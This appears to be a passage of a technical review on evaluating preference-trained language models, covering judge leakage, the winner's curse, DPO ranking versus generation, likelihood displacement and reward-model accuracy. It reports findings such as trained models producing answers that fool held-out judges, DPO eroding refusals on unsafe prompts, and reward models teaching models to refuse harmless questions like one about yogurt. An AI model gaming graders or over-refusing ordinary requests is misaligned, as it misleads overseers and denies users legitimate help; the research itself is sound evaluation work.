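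The overlap-based metrics understated the gains in Japanese. BLEU and a version of chrF rose only slightly and then declined beyond 16 to 32 candidates, and they never ranked a small model with many samples above a larger one with a single sample, although human raters did. On English–Icelandic, where the models were weak, every neural metric kept rising with more candidates, while the overlap scores of all but the 72-billion-parameter model fell. The selected translations contained stretches of unrelated languages such as Chinese, so the drop in overlap scores seems to have been correct, though no human ratings confirm it. When a related grader shows a gain and an unrelated one shows a loss, the disagreement alone therefore doesn't show which is right.

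### Judges related to the source of the training data

The selector and grader can also share errors through training data. Developers often fine-tune a small "student" model on text from a large model and then use a large model to judge the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the data generator and the judge are the same model, when one is derived from the other by training, and when both belong to the same model family.

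In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and Li and colleagues trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The students then competed in pairs, judged by the models that had generated their training data. The *preference leakage score* is how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a fraction of that average, averaged over both students. If two equally good students each got 62% from their own judge and 38% from the other's, the score would be 24%.

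The following scores are for GPT-4o and Gemini, with students based on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral:

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
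| Same family, older series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the two middle rows, the final student learned from another student that had been trained on the judge's own text, not from that text directly. Its score was still almost as high as with direct training.

The score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero (−0.1% with one type of student and 1.7% with another). Li and colleagues treat these pairs as exceptions to the leakage. But the score measures only how much two judges differ, so it would also be zero if both judges overrated both students for the same reason. Ruling that out would require human comparisons of the students.

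Style accounts for part of the effect. The judges recognised their own students' answers with only 30% to 53% accuracy, but a small trained classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the GPT–Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the format lowered it to 9.8%. Leakage grew steadily with the share of a judge's text in the training data, with no safe threshold.

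Leakage also depended on the training method. The leakage score was 23.6% when the student learned to imitate the judge's text, but 5.2% when it was trained with DPO on the judge's labels for pairs of the student's own answers. The DPO setup is closer to a reranking study whose selector learned from a judge's labels. A study in which the judge or a related model wrote some of the stored responses is exposed to the stronger leakage through style.

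### Programs that a judge accepts and unit tests reject

Researchers can measure leakage without human raters when a program can check the answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write 16 solutions to each of 120 recent programming problems. The same model then judged every solution without seeing a correct answer or running the code. Hidden unit tests determined which solutions worked.

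Zhou calculated how far the judge's acceptance rate for the solutions it selected exceeded their actual pass rate. The gap was 20 percentage points with one solution per problem and 58.8 points with best-of-16 (95% interval 50.6 to 66.9). The actual pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%, but an evaluation that relied on the judge would have reported acceptance rising from about 47% to 88%.

Almost none of the selector's reported gain was real here, compared with half in the model at the start of this section. This is partly because the judge only accepts or rejects each program. If it accepts one bad program out of 16 on a problem the writer can't solve, that program counts as a success, so acceptance rises with the number of candidates even if the judge can't tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

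Zhou repeated the calculation with other judges on the same 1,920 programs, each judge selecting and grading for itself, under a strict or a lenient instruction:

| Judge | Gap at best-of-16, strict | Gap at best-of-16, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (wrote the programs) | 0.588 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | not tested |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.106 | 0.722 |
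| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | 0.155 |

Every cell used the same programs and tests, so wording alone moved the Llama judge's gap by 83 percentage points. The negative gap under the strict instruction doesn't show that the judge was accurate. In a related test with a strict prompt, it rejected every wrong program but also 90% of the correct ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones.

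Different judges also accepted the same wrong programs. In an earlier audit of single solutions, three judges from two model families all accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.38 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. In a study that selects with one judge and grades with another, this overlap is the shared error $\rho$ in the worked model.

An acceptance rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap between it and the true success rate can't exceed the true failure rate, which was 71% for the selected programs. When a model already answers most questions correctly, even a careless grader can't overstate its success by much. The risk of overstatement is greatest on problems near or beyond the model's ability, where an improvement would also be most interesting.

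### Scoring the same answers with another reward model

An alignment evaluation usually has no unit tests, so researchers replace the reward model instead. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) does this for models that trade one goal against another on request. An instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" sets the balance. Plotting a method's results at many settings gives a curve, called a *front*, of harmlessness against helpfulness. A method whose front is further out achieves more of both.

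Lee and colleagues scored each method's answers with the reward models that had guided training, then rescored the same answers with reward models that no method had used. Their own method, MAESTRO, stayed ahead on both datasets. The front of another method, Rewards-in-Context, fell to well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Because the answers were the same, only the change of reward models can explain the drop. Rewards-in-Context writes target reward values into the prompt and trains the model to imitate answers that achieved them, so it depends heavily on the particular reward models that supplied the values.

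However, rescoring did not overturn a winning result. On one of the two datasets, Rewards-in-Context already ranked last of five methods under the training reward models, measured by the area its front covered (6.60, compared with 10.59 for MAESTRO).

The held-out harmlessness reward model also exposed a fault in the original one. On a dataset that includes many innocent questions, models with a high harmlessness setting refused to answer even "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The original reward model gave these refusals positive scores, while the held-out one gave them negative scores. All the methods had learned to refuse because they were trained on the same reward. Ranking the methods would not have revealed the fault, because the fault raised all their scores.

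Lee and colleagues regard the second dataset as the cleaner comparison because most of its prompts asked for something harmful and a refusal was appropriate. The yogurt case is persuasive because a refusal is obviously a bad answer. In less obvious cases, a sign change shows that one of the two reward models is wrong, but not which one.

### Choosing and reporting on the same test items

A result can be inflated even with a perfect grader. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts for a model on 200 multiple-choice questions with an error-free official answer key. Every prompt has a true accuracy of 30%. By chance, their measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so if they vary independently, the best of the ten averages about 35%. The reported score is inflated because the researcher used the same questions to choose the best-scoring prompt and to measure its accuracy,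 an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

Fresh questions remove the winner's curse, and using more questions reduces it. With 20,000 questions, the inflation in this example falls from 5 points to 0.5. Evaluation leakage remains however many fresh questions are used, because the selector will favour the same kinds of bad answer on the new ones. Removing it requires a grader whose errors differ from the selector's.

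A reranking study can have both problems. If it tests several values of n and reports the highest graded quality, the winner's curse biases that result upward, in addition to any error from the grader.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the curse in prompts chosen by two automatic search methods. They tested 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, with four search budgets. The winning prompts' scores on the questions used to choose them were 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, when averaged within each combination of subject and search method.

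Some of that difference is not error, because the reference value is the performance of a mixture of all the shortlisted prompts, weighted by a smooth function of their scores. At Zhang and colleagues' setting, a prompt with 35% accuracy gets only about 5% more weight than one with 30%, so the mixture is close to a plain average, which a good prompt should beat. Another of their methods gives a cleaner comparison. It repeatedly splits the questions in half, picks the best prompt on one half and reports its score on the other. The reused winner's score was between 0.7 and 0.9 points higher than this in all four combinations. That gap still slightly overstates the winner's curse, since half the questions identify the best prompt less reliably than all of them do.

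An inflation of less than a point would be negligible compared with the 59-point gap in Zhou's experiment, but it matters when two alignment methods differ by only a point.

### How far each remedy goes

The most common remedy is a held-out grader, which costs little on stored text because the responses already exist. It works best when its errors have different origins from the selector's: other training data, another model family, another type of scoring. In Kovacs and colleagues' grid, moving from the selector's own score to an unrelated neural metric removed more than half of the apparent gain, but people saw no general improvement in what remained. To know how much is left, an evaluator needs human or verified grades on some responses, which make it possible to calculate both scorers' errors and correlate them. The sample should include selected responses, where errors may be more closely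 related than in random text. (The transport audit works in a similar way.)

Pombal and colleagues propose a statistical correction. Using systems that the interfering metric never influenced, they train a regression to predict that metric's score from many other metrics, and use its prediction in place of the inflated score. On a 2024 translation test set, the predicted scores ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics did in most language pairs. The correction removes distortion specific to one metric, but an error common to all the metrics remains in the prediction.

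An *ensemble* is a selector that combines scores from several metrics. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. In the human evaluation, the best ensemble significantly outperformed greedy decoding and was the top system in five of six language pairs. In the shipping example, CometKiwi and COMET22 gave the mistranslation low scores, and an ensemble that included them avoided it.

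Ensembles improve selection but can make a held-out grader less trustworthy. Suppose the selector in the worked model is the average of four scorers whose errors have pairwise correlations of 0.5. True quality rises by 1.39 instead of 1.25. But averaging cancels the errors peculiar to each scorer and keeps the ones they share, so selection more strongly favors responses whose scores are inflated by the shared errors. A fifth scorer of the same kind, used as the grader, measures a gain of 2.08, which overstates the true gain by 0.69 instead of 0.62.

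Zhou found a much larger effect of this kind on school mathematics problems. The training rewarded a model only when judges from three families all accepted its answer. Afterward, a fourth judge not used in the training accepted 85% of the model's wrong answers, up from 56%, though the model's true accuracy hadn't changed. The extra pressure came from training, which can go further than choosing among 16 stored answers.

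Tasks with verifiable answers can be graded without a judge. Unit tests and answer keys aren't affected by style, and their errors are mostly unrelated to a reward model's. But they only work for tasks with checkable answers, and they only measure the property they check. A program can pass its tests and still be insecure, and an answer key can't measure how gently a response breaks bad news. The tests used for grading must also not be used for selection. A study that picks programs that pass ten tests and then reports the pass rate on the same ten reintroduces leakage.

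A judge can imitate verification by solving the problem before it looks at the candidate's answer. On the programming problems, Zhou found that this reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 0.378 to 0.227, but increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method requires a judge that can do the task and a final answer to compare, so it cannot be used for most open-ended conversation.

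Human comparison is the usual last resort. The raters should be blind to which system wrote each answer and how the selector scored it. With 400 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about 5 percentage points either way, so human studies of ordinary size can confirm only large gains.

Human graders can also share a selector's errors, because reward models learn from human preferences. If raters favour long, confident answers, the reward model learns to favour them, the selector picks them, and new raters approve of them. The human grades then measure approval accurately but overstate how correct the answers are. Zhou cites earlier experiments in which both people and preference models sometimes chose convincingly written answers over correct ones.

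In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to control for both kinds of human error while building a search assistant for the social platform RedNote. Their reward system combined fixed rules with language-model judges, which two groups of annotators helped calibrate. A blind group saw only the question and the answer. An assisted group also saw the judge's reasoning and evidence, which helped them catch plausible falsehoods but could bias them towards the judge's verdict. Senior experts settled disagreements between the groups.

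Scores from that reward system would have been weak evidence for an assistant trained to maximise them, so the evaluation also used human judgments of answers to search queries and a live test with RedNote's users. In the live test, the new assistant raised the rate of "valid consumption", a measure of engagement with the answers, by 1.03% and reduced repeat searches by 2.81% compared with the existing one. This test doesn't depend on the reward system, and it measures the trained model's own answers. But users may also read a convincing wrong answer and stop searching.

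## Training experiments that compare ranking of stored pairs with generation

Even if every stored response had a correct grade, a policy that ranks the responses well might not write well. Researchers compare the two abilities by training a policy, measuring how well it ranks stored pairs, and having a grader assess answers it generates. The first detailed comparisons, from 2024, found that ranking and generation can improve together early in training but later stop improving together. Experiments from 2026 found the same pattern.

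### Two definitions of a correct ranking

The two main experiments from 2024 used different definitions of ranking accuracy, which partly explains why their figures look so different. The strict definition compares the policy's log-likelihoods for the two responses. The relative definition first subtracts the reference policy's log-likelihood for each response, so it measures only whether training has made the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

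Let $c = \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big)$ be the reference policy's initial bias towards the rejected response, and let $m$ be the shift that training has produced towards the preferred one:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + c.$$

A ranking is correct by the relative definition if $m > 0$ and by the strict one if $m > c$. DPO's loss on the pair is $\log(1 + e^{-\beta m})$, which starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69, so any fall in the loss satisfies the relative definition. The strict one can require far more. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, proved that a policy ranks the pair correctly in the strict sense only once the loss has fallen to

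$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\beta c}\big).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 10$, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.31. A bias of 10 is ordinary for long text, even though it makes the rejected response 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one. If each token lowers the log-probability by about one nat, a preferred response that is ten tokens longer starts with this disadvantage. With $c = 50$, the loss would have to fall to 0.007.

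Suppose training stops when the loss on the first pair is 0.50. Then $m$ is 4.3, and the ranking is correct by the relative definition, but the rejected response is still about 290 times as likely as the preferred one.

Perfect training wouldn't always reverse the order either. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's ratio of $y_w$ to $y_l$ by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 10$, that policy reverses the order only if more than 73% of people prefer $y_w$.

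### Ranking and win rate during DPO training

Chen and colleagues applied the strict definition to open models that had gone through preference training, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. The models ranked fewer than 60% of examples correctly on common preference datasets. On one of them, AlpacaFarm, four models scored 40–42%, or 53–54% after an adjustment for response length. Zephyr's unadjusted score was 42%, but perfect training could have brought it to about 99%.

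Ranking accuracy can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because the preferred response is often the longer one, and longer texts have lower total probabilities. These low scores are therefore weak evidence about what the models write, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

They also trained three models with DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the run they describe in most detail, which used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss fell steadily, mainly because the margin widened on pairs that the reference policy already ranked correctly. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that were initially misranked.

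Chen and colleagues had successive versions of the Pythia model write 500 responses, which GPT-4 judged. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling when the two measures began to diverge, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the divergence.

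A second experiment varied how strongly the loss depends on the reference policy, from not at all to twice the usual amount. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the reference policy had more influence. Chen and colleagues speculate that widening the margins too far damages writing abilities the model acquired before preference training.

This experiment used one small model, one dataset and prompts from the training data, but *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence on HH-RLHF with accuracy measured on held-out pairs. DPO's accuracy kept improving as the policy moved away from its reference, while its win rate against the reference peaked and then declined. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on the policy's own responses, the learned reward and the win rate rose together throughout the tested range.

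But both studies also support the view that ranking accuracy is a useful signal while the policy remains close to its starting point. He and colleagues found that, in that range, DPO even achieved higher win rates than GRPO at a comparable KL divergence. *AMaPO* (2025) tracks training mainly by ranking accuracy because measuring win rates repeatedly is resource-intensive, and it describes accuracy as predictive only within a certain range of KL.

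It is hard to know where the range ends. Chen and colleagues measured distance by how far the model's weights had moved, and He and colleagues measured it by KL divergence, but neither study provides a cutoff for a different model. Ranking accuracy rises on both sides of the peak in win rate, so an evaluator can't use it to tell which side a policy is on.

### Policies that rank worse and write better

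The split might be a flaw of training on stored pairs, or it might reflect a deeper difference between ranking and writing. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, compared policies trained on stored pairs ("offline") with policies trained on their own fresh responses ("online"). Both used the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes each pair's margin towards a fixed target.

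The study adapted the gold reward model design, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold model to relabel stored pairs from four datasets, which covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. Offline policies trained directly on these pairs. For online training, a 770-million-parameter preference model learned from the same pairs and then labelled the policy's new responses. Online training therefore had no more information about the gold model's preferences than offline training did. The gold model then compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent.

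The online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline policies at the same KL divergence, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. But the offline policies ranked the stored pairs more accurately, with an accuracy of 60–70% by the relative definition, while the online policies stayed below 50%.

This reversal arose partly because the offline policies had trained on the pairs used for the test. Each estimate also used only 256 pairs, so its 95% margin of error was about six percentage points, and a score just below 50% is hard to distinguish from chance. Comparing the offline policies only with one another removes that training advantage, and this comparison showed little correlation between accuracy and win rate. Tang and colleagues also tested how policies ranked pairs of their own responses, and even the online policies did no better than chance.

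So a policy can learn to write better responses without learning to rank responses. Tang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the responses used in online training keep changing. As soon as the policy gets slightly better at ranking one batch of its responses, it starts to write different ones. Training never stays on a fixed set for long, but it keeps shifting the policy's probability towards better text.

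### Coverage without the right order

An obvious explanation for the offline policies' weaker writing is coverage, since online training produces responses that the stored pairs don't contain. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair of responses from an online run, with its label, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, with the same updates and almost the same final policy. They then shuffled the pairs, so the new policy saw the same responses and labels in a random order.

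Shuffling removed most of online training's advantage on three of the four datasets, where the policies trained on shuffled data did little better than the ordinary offline policies. On the Chatbot Arena data, they came much closer to online training. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the training pairs need to resemble what the policy currently generates but don't have to match it exactly.

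Coverage mattered more under other conditions. When training imitated the better response in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. On two of three tasks, the gap between shuffled data and online training also shrank as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The gap between the original stored pairs and online training shrank more slowly. It's therefore unclear how much of the result would remain in today's much larger models. All the preferences were also simulated, and the experiments didn't test whether the policies generalized to new prompts.

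In a further test, Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with the best online policies and used them for offline training. The resulting policies were only slightly better than their starting point, even though the responses they learned from were much better than their own. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting policy.

Theory also suggests that coverage is not sufficient. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with unlimited preference data and a model too limited to represent the correct rewards. In this example, whether DPO improves the policy depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and some frequencies make it worse. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) claims that DPO cannot promote good behaviour if the data has too few examples of it, however low the loss falls. This does not always hold, because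 DPO can promote an unseen response that shares features with stored ones, as in the simulation in *The Importance of Online Data*.

### Where the probability goes

A policy can rank a pair better and write worse text only if some probability moves to responses outside the pair. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with refusal A 40% of the time, refusal B 35% of the time, and the requested instructions 25% of the time. After the model is trained to prefer A to B, the probabilities are 20%, 2% and 78%. Refusal A was slightly more likely than B and is now ten times as likely, so the ranking has improved by either definition. But the refusal rate has fallen from 75% to 22%.

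*Unintentional Unalignment*, by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, uses the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the probability of preferred responses while the loss improves. In the paper's one-token experiments, this was sometimes harmless. For example, Llama-3-8B's probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" were among the tokens that became more likely. In the harmful cases, tokens with a different or opposite meaning became more likely.

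Razin and colleagues' experiment on refusals resembles ordinary safety training. Two chat models each wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither of the responses were refusals, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

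Both models became much less safe after training intended only to make them refuse. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on test prompts were similar. Each model had written its own pairs, so stored text from another model can't be the cause.

The cause was that in more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and two refusals produce similar hidden states. Training that lowers the probability of one refusal therefore tends to lower the other. Razin and colleagues derived a score for this similarity,

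$$\Big\langle \sum_k h_k^{+},\ \sum_{j} h_j^{-} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_k^{+} \Big\|^2,$$

where $h_k^{+}$ and $h_j^{-}$ are the hidden states at each position of the preferred and rejected responses. A high score predicts more displacement. In a test on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, they trained models on five groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The order of the scores exactly matched the severity of displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict it.

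Razin and colleagues also used the score to filter the training data. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. The problem returned when they kept more than about 15%, so the remedy requires discarding most of the data.

Displacement also appears in less specialized training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports severe displacement for a significant portion of 92,900 preferred summaries after one pass of DPO training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tang and colleagues saw the average likelihood of preferred stored responses fall in all their experiments, including the online ones, where writing improved. A falling likelihood is therefore a reason to check the generated text, but it doesn't prove damage.

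Whether the preferred response has become more likely than under the reference policy may be a better warning sign than the margin. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for a customer-service agent. Some had a high margin but had made previously correct behaviour less likely, and one scored almost zero on banking tasks. This measure was a better guide to choosing a version than either margin or ranking accuracy. A study of stored pairs can easily report it, because calculating it doesn't require generating new text.

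### Near-perfect rankings and repeated words

Ranking and generation results differ most in *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026), which trained 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model learned to rank lists of four responses to driving situations by the severity of their physical consequences. The loss compared the responses' average log-likelihood per token and did not use a reference policy.

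After training, Llama-2-7B ranked the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But when it generated text, 96% of its samples degenerated, almost all by repeating the meaningless token "textt". Fourteen of the 17 models collapsed in a similar way, though some did so only with more training, up to six times the usual amount.

Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the final hidden state that is nearly the same at every position and for both good and bad responses. In the four collapsed runs they examined, adding this shift to the base model lowered the log-likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the difference between them by at most 2.7 nats on average. A ranking loss depends only on this difference, so it does little to prevent the shift. Adding the shift to an otherwise unchanged base model also made it collapse,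 while random shifts of the same size did not.

Penalizing the shift during training prevented the collapse in the four models tested, and ranking accuracy remained about the same. Training with and without the penalty therefore produced pairs of real policies that rank unseen responses almost equally well, although one writes normal text and the other repeats a single word. Policies A and B in the medicine example were constructed to have the same property.

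Tracking the likelihood of the preferred response would not have revealed every failure. For Gemma-2-9B, this likelihood rose slightly during training, yet 11 of the 12 samples examined were full of forms of the word "crash".

Standard DPO did not collapse. A DPO-like loss almost stops pushing once the scaled margin reaches about 5. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a typical response of 182 tokens, DPO reaches that point at a difference of about 0.3 nats per token. The per-token loss, with $\beta = 0.12$, continues to about 42. SimPO, a widely used method that also averages over tokens, lies between them. Li and colleagues compared the methods on UltraFeedback, with a public reward model judging each policy's responses against those of its starting model:

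| Method and starting model | Amount of training | Margin where pushing stops (nats per token) | Repetitive or nearly empty samples | Win rate over start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2 base | usual | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, Llama-2 base | usual | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3 | usual | 3.0 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3 | three times | 3.0 | 0% | 34% |
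| DPO, Llama-2 base | usual | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama-2 base | three times | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

The fine-tuned Llama-3 model is the most realistic starting point for SimPO, because developers normally teach a model to follow instructions before they train it on preferences. Its responses improved with the usual amount of SimPO training, but with three times as much they became worse than before the training. The base model trained with SimPO rarely repeated itself, but its samples were strings of unrelated words, a failure that counting repetitions would not have revealed.

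Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, higher ranking accuracy went with a lower win rate. The rank correlation was −0.78 with one reward model as the judge and −0.79 with another. The correlation may mostly reflect differences between methods, because the runs used different losses and their ranking accuracy was apparently based on average likelihood per token, which SimPO and the per-token loss optimize directly and DPO does not. It therefore doesn't show that improving a policy's ranking generally makes its responses worse. Still, choosing among these runs by ranking accuracy would have tended to select runs with lower win rates.

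The judges were reward models, not people, and most of the starting models had no instruction training. The largest of the 17 models in the driving experiments had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading systems have.

### Stored answers and generated answers in other evaluations

Researchers also use likelihoods of stored answers to measure bias or misalignment, and these results can also differ from what a model writes. Haseeb and Tahir's three badly behaved models had final margins close to zero, but comparing each model with its state before fine-tuning revealed a problem. On 50 stored pairs, the margin moved towards the misaligned response by 0.448 nats per token for the medical model, 0.470 for the financial model and 0.412 for the sports model. It moved in that direction in 149 of the 150 cases.

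The shift was less informative about how often each model gave misaligned responses. On a larger set of 168 prompts, with eight responses to each, a judge classed 26.8% of the medical model's responses as misaligned, 34.5% of the financial model's and 27.3% of the sports model's. The financial model had the largest shift and the highest rate, but its shift was only 5% larger than the medical model's, while its rate was nearly 30% higher.

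Haseeb and Tahir then replaced some of the fine-tuned models' internal components with those of the original model. On nine stored pairs, replacing three components lowered the average margins by 0.057, 0.120 and 0.100 for the medical, financial and sports models. Replacing those three and two others lowered the rates of misaligned responses to the same prompts by 16, 38 and 31 percentage points. The two sets of reductions rank the models in the same order and are roughly proportional. With three related models and nine prompts, this could be chance, but it fits the idea that small changes to one model are easier to detect from likelihoods than differences between models.

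Multiple-choice questions should be the easiest case for ranking fixed responses, because the stored answers include nearly everything the model is supposed to say. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B did better or worse on 1,800 exam questions when the prompt assigned it a persona, such as a woman or a refugee. They scored the model both by the letter it generated and by which of the four letters had the highest likelihood. Likelihood scoring gave steadier results, with an average standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points compared with 2.0 for generated letters, and smaller differences between personas.

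Sorokovikova and colleagues regard the extra variation in generated answers as noise. This is plausible because only one difference between personas was statistically significant, and it appeared in the generated answers. But if users receive generated answers, they experience this variation, which likelihood scoring does not measure.

The task mattered more than the scoring method. When four other models generated exam answers, only 5 of 720 comparisons between personas were significant before correction for multiple testing. When the researchers asked four models what starting salary a user should request, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant, often with lower figures for women than for men. The two tasks measure different things, so this isn't a direct test of ranking against generation, but it does show that a model can appear nearly unbiased on fixed answers and still give biased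 advice.

Judging a model by the likelihood it assigns to stored text can also make it look worse than judging it by what it writes. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether preference training makes models respond less like people. They used two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and two collections of online answers that people had written and voted on.

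In the first experiment, the researchers trained every version of a model on the same human responses and varied only the weights on those responses. Giving more weight to popular answers widened the margin between preferred and rejected responses on new pairs, but it also made unseen human responses less likely than equal weighting did. Favouring unpopular answers also made unseen human responses less likely, as did random weights in all 40 runs that used them, so the loss came from unequal weighting itself rather than from anything specific to people's preferences.

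Yuan and colleagues then trained the original models with DPO on pairs of human responses. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the margin improved and unseen human responses became less likely. Yet in three of the four, the text the models generated moved closer to human responses, as measured by the distance between embeddings. Researchers who looked only at stored text would conclude that the models had become less human-like.

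The measures can disagree because a policy's average log-likelihood falls sharply if it makes even a few kinds of human answer extremely improbable, while a comparison of samples mostly reflects what the policy usually writes. The disagreement also depended on the starting point. When Yuan and colleagues first trained the models to imitate the human responses and then applied DPO, both measures showed them moving away from human behaviour in all four combinations.

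## Studies that correlate reward-model accuracy with later performance

The least compute-intensive way to choose among several reward models is to pick the one with the highest ranking accuracy on stored pairs. Because a reward model only has to score responses, its accuracy might predict how good a policy it will produce, even though a policy's own ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its writing after long training. To test this, researchers train or steer a policy with each reward model and check whether more accurate reward models produce better policies.

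### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues ran the most realistic version of this test, using each of nine popular reward models to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, mostly from Chatbot Arena. Each reward model scored the responses, and the one it scored highest became the preferred response. The rejected response was the one at a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for every reward model. The researchers then used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's pairs, keeping all other settings the same.

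Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine policies and three untrained models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes.

| Reward model | Accuracy on stored human votes | Rank correlation with users' order of 20 models | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
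| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The Arena score is a rating computed from the votes. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which means users would prefer it to the worst about 56% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. The untrained model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced policies that users liked no better than the untrained model.

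Reward-model accuracy on stored human votes correlated most strongly with the final scores, at 0.77. Accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones also correlated with the final scores, especially on mathematics, but slightly less strongly. This makes sense because the final scores measured what users liked, and users don't always prefer the correct answer.

Other measures did not predict later performance. The stored votes compare responses from 20 language models, so a reward model's scores can also be used to rank those models. Agreement between this ranking and the users' ranking had almost no correlation with the final scores. Skywork Gemma 27B came closest to the users' ranking but had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs. This is possible because errors on single pairs average out over thousands of them, so a slight tendency to favour the better model is enough to rank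 the models correctly, whereas training a policy requires the right answer on each pair.

RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of stored pairs, had a negative correlation with the final scores.

### Recognising the author instead of the answer

The failure of the 20-model ranking may have another cause. If two stored responses come from different models, a scorer can often pick the better one by recognising which model produced it. Suppose the stronger model in each pair wins 65% of users' votes on average. A scorer that identified every model by its style and always favoured the stronger one would reach 65% accuracy and order the models perfectly, without judging any answer. It would do no better than chance on two responses from the same model, and all of Frick and colleagues' training pairs were of that kind.

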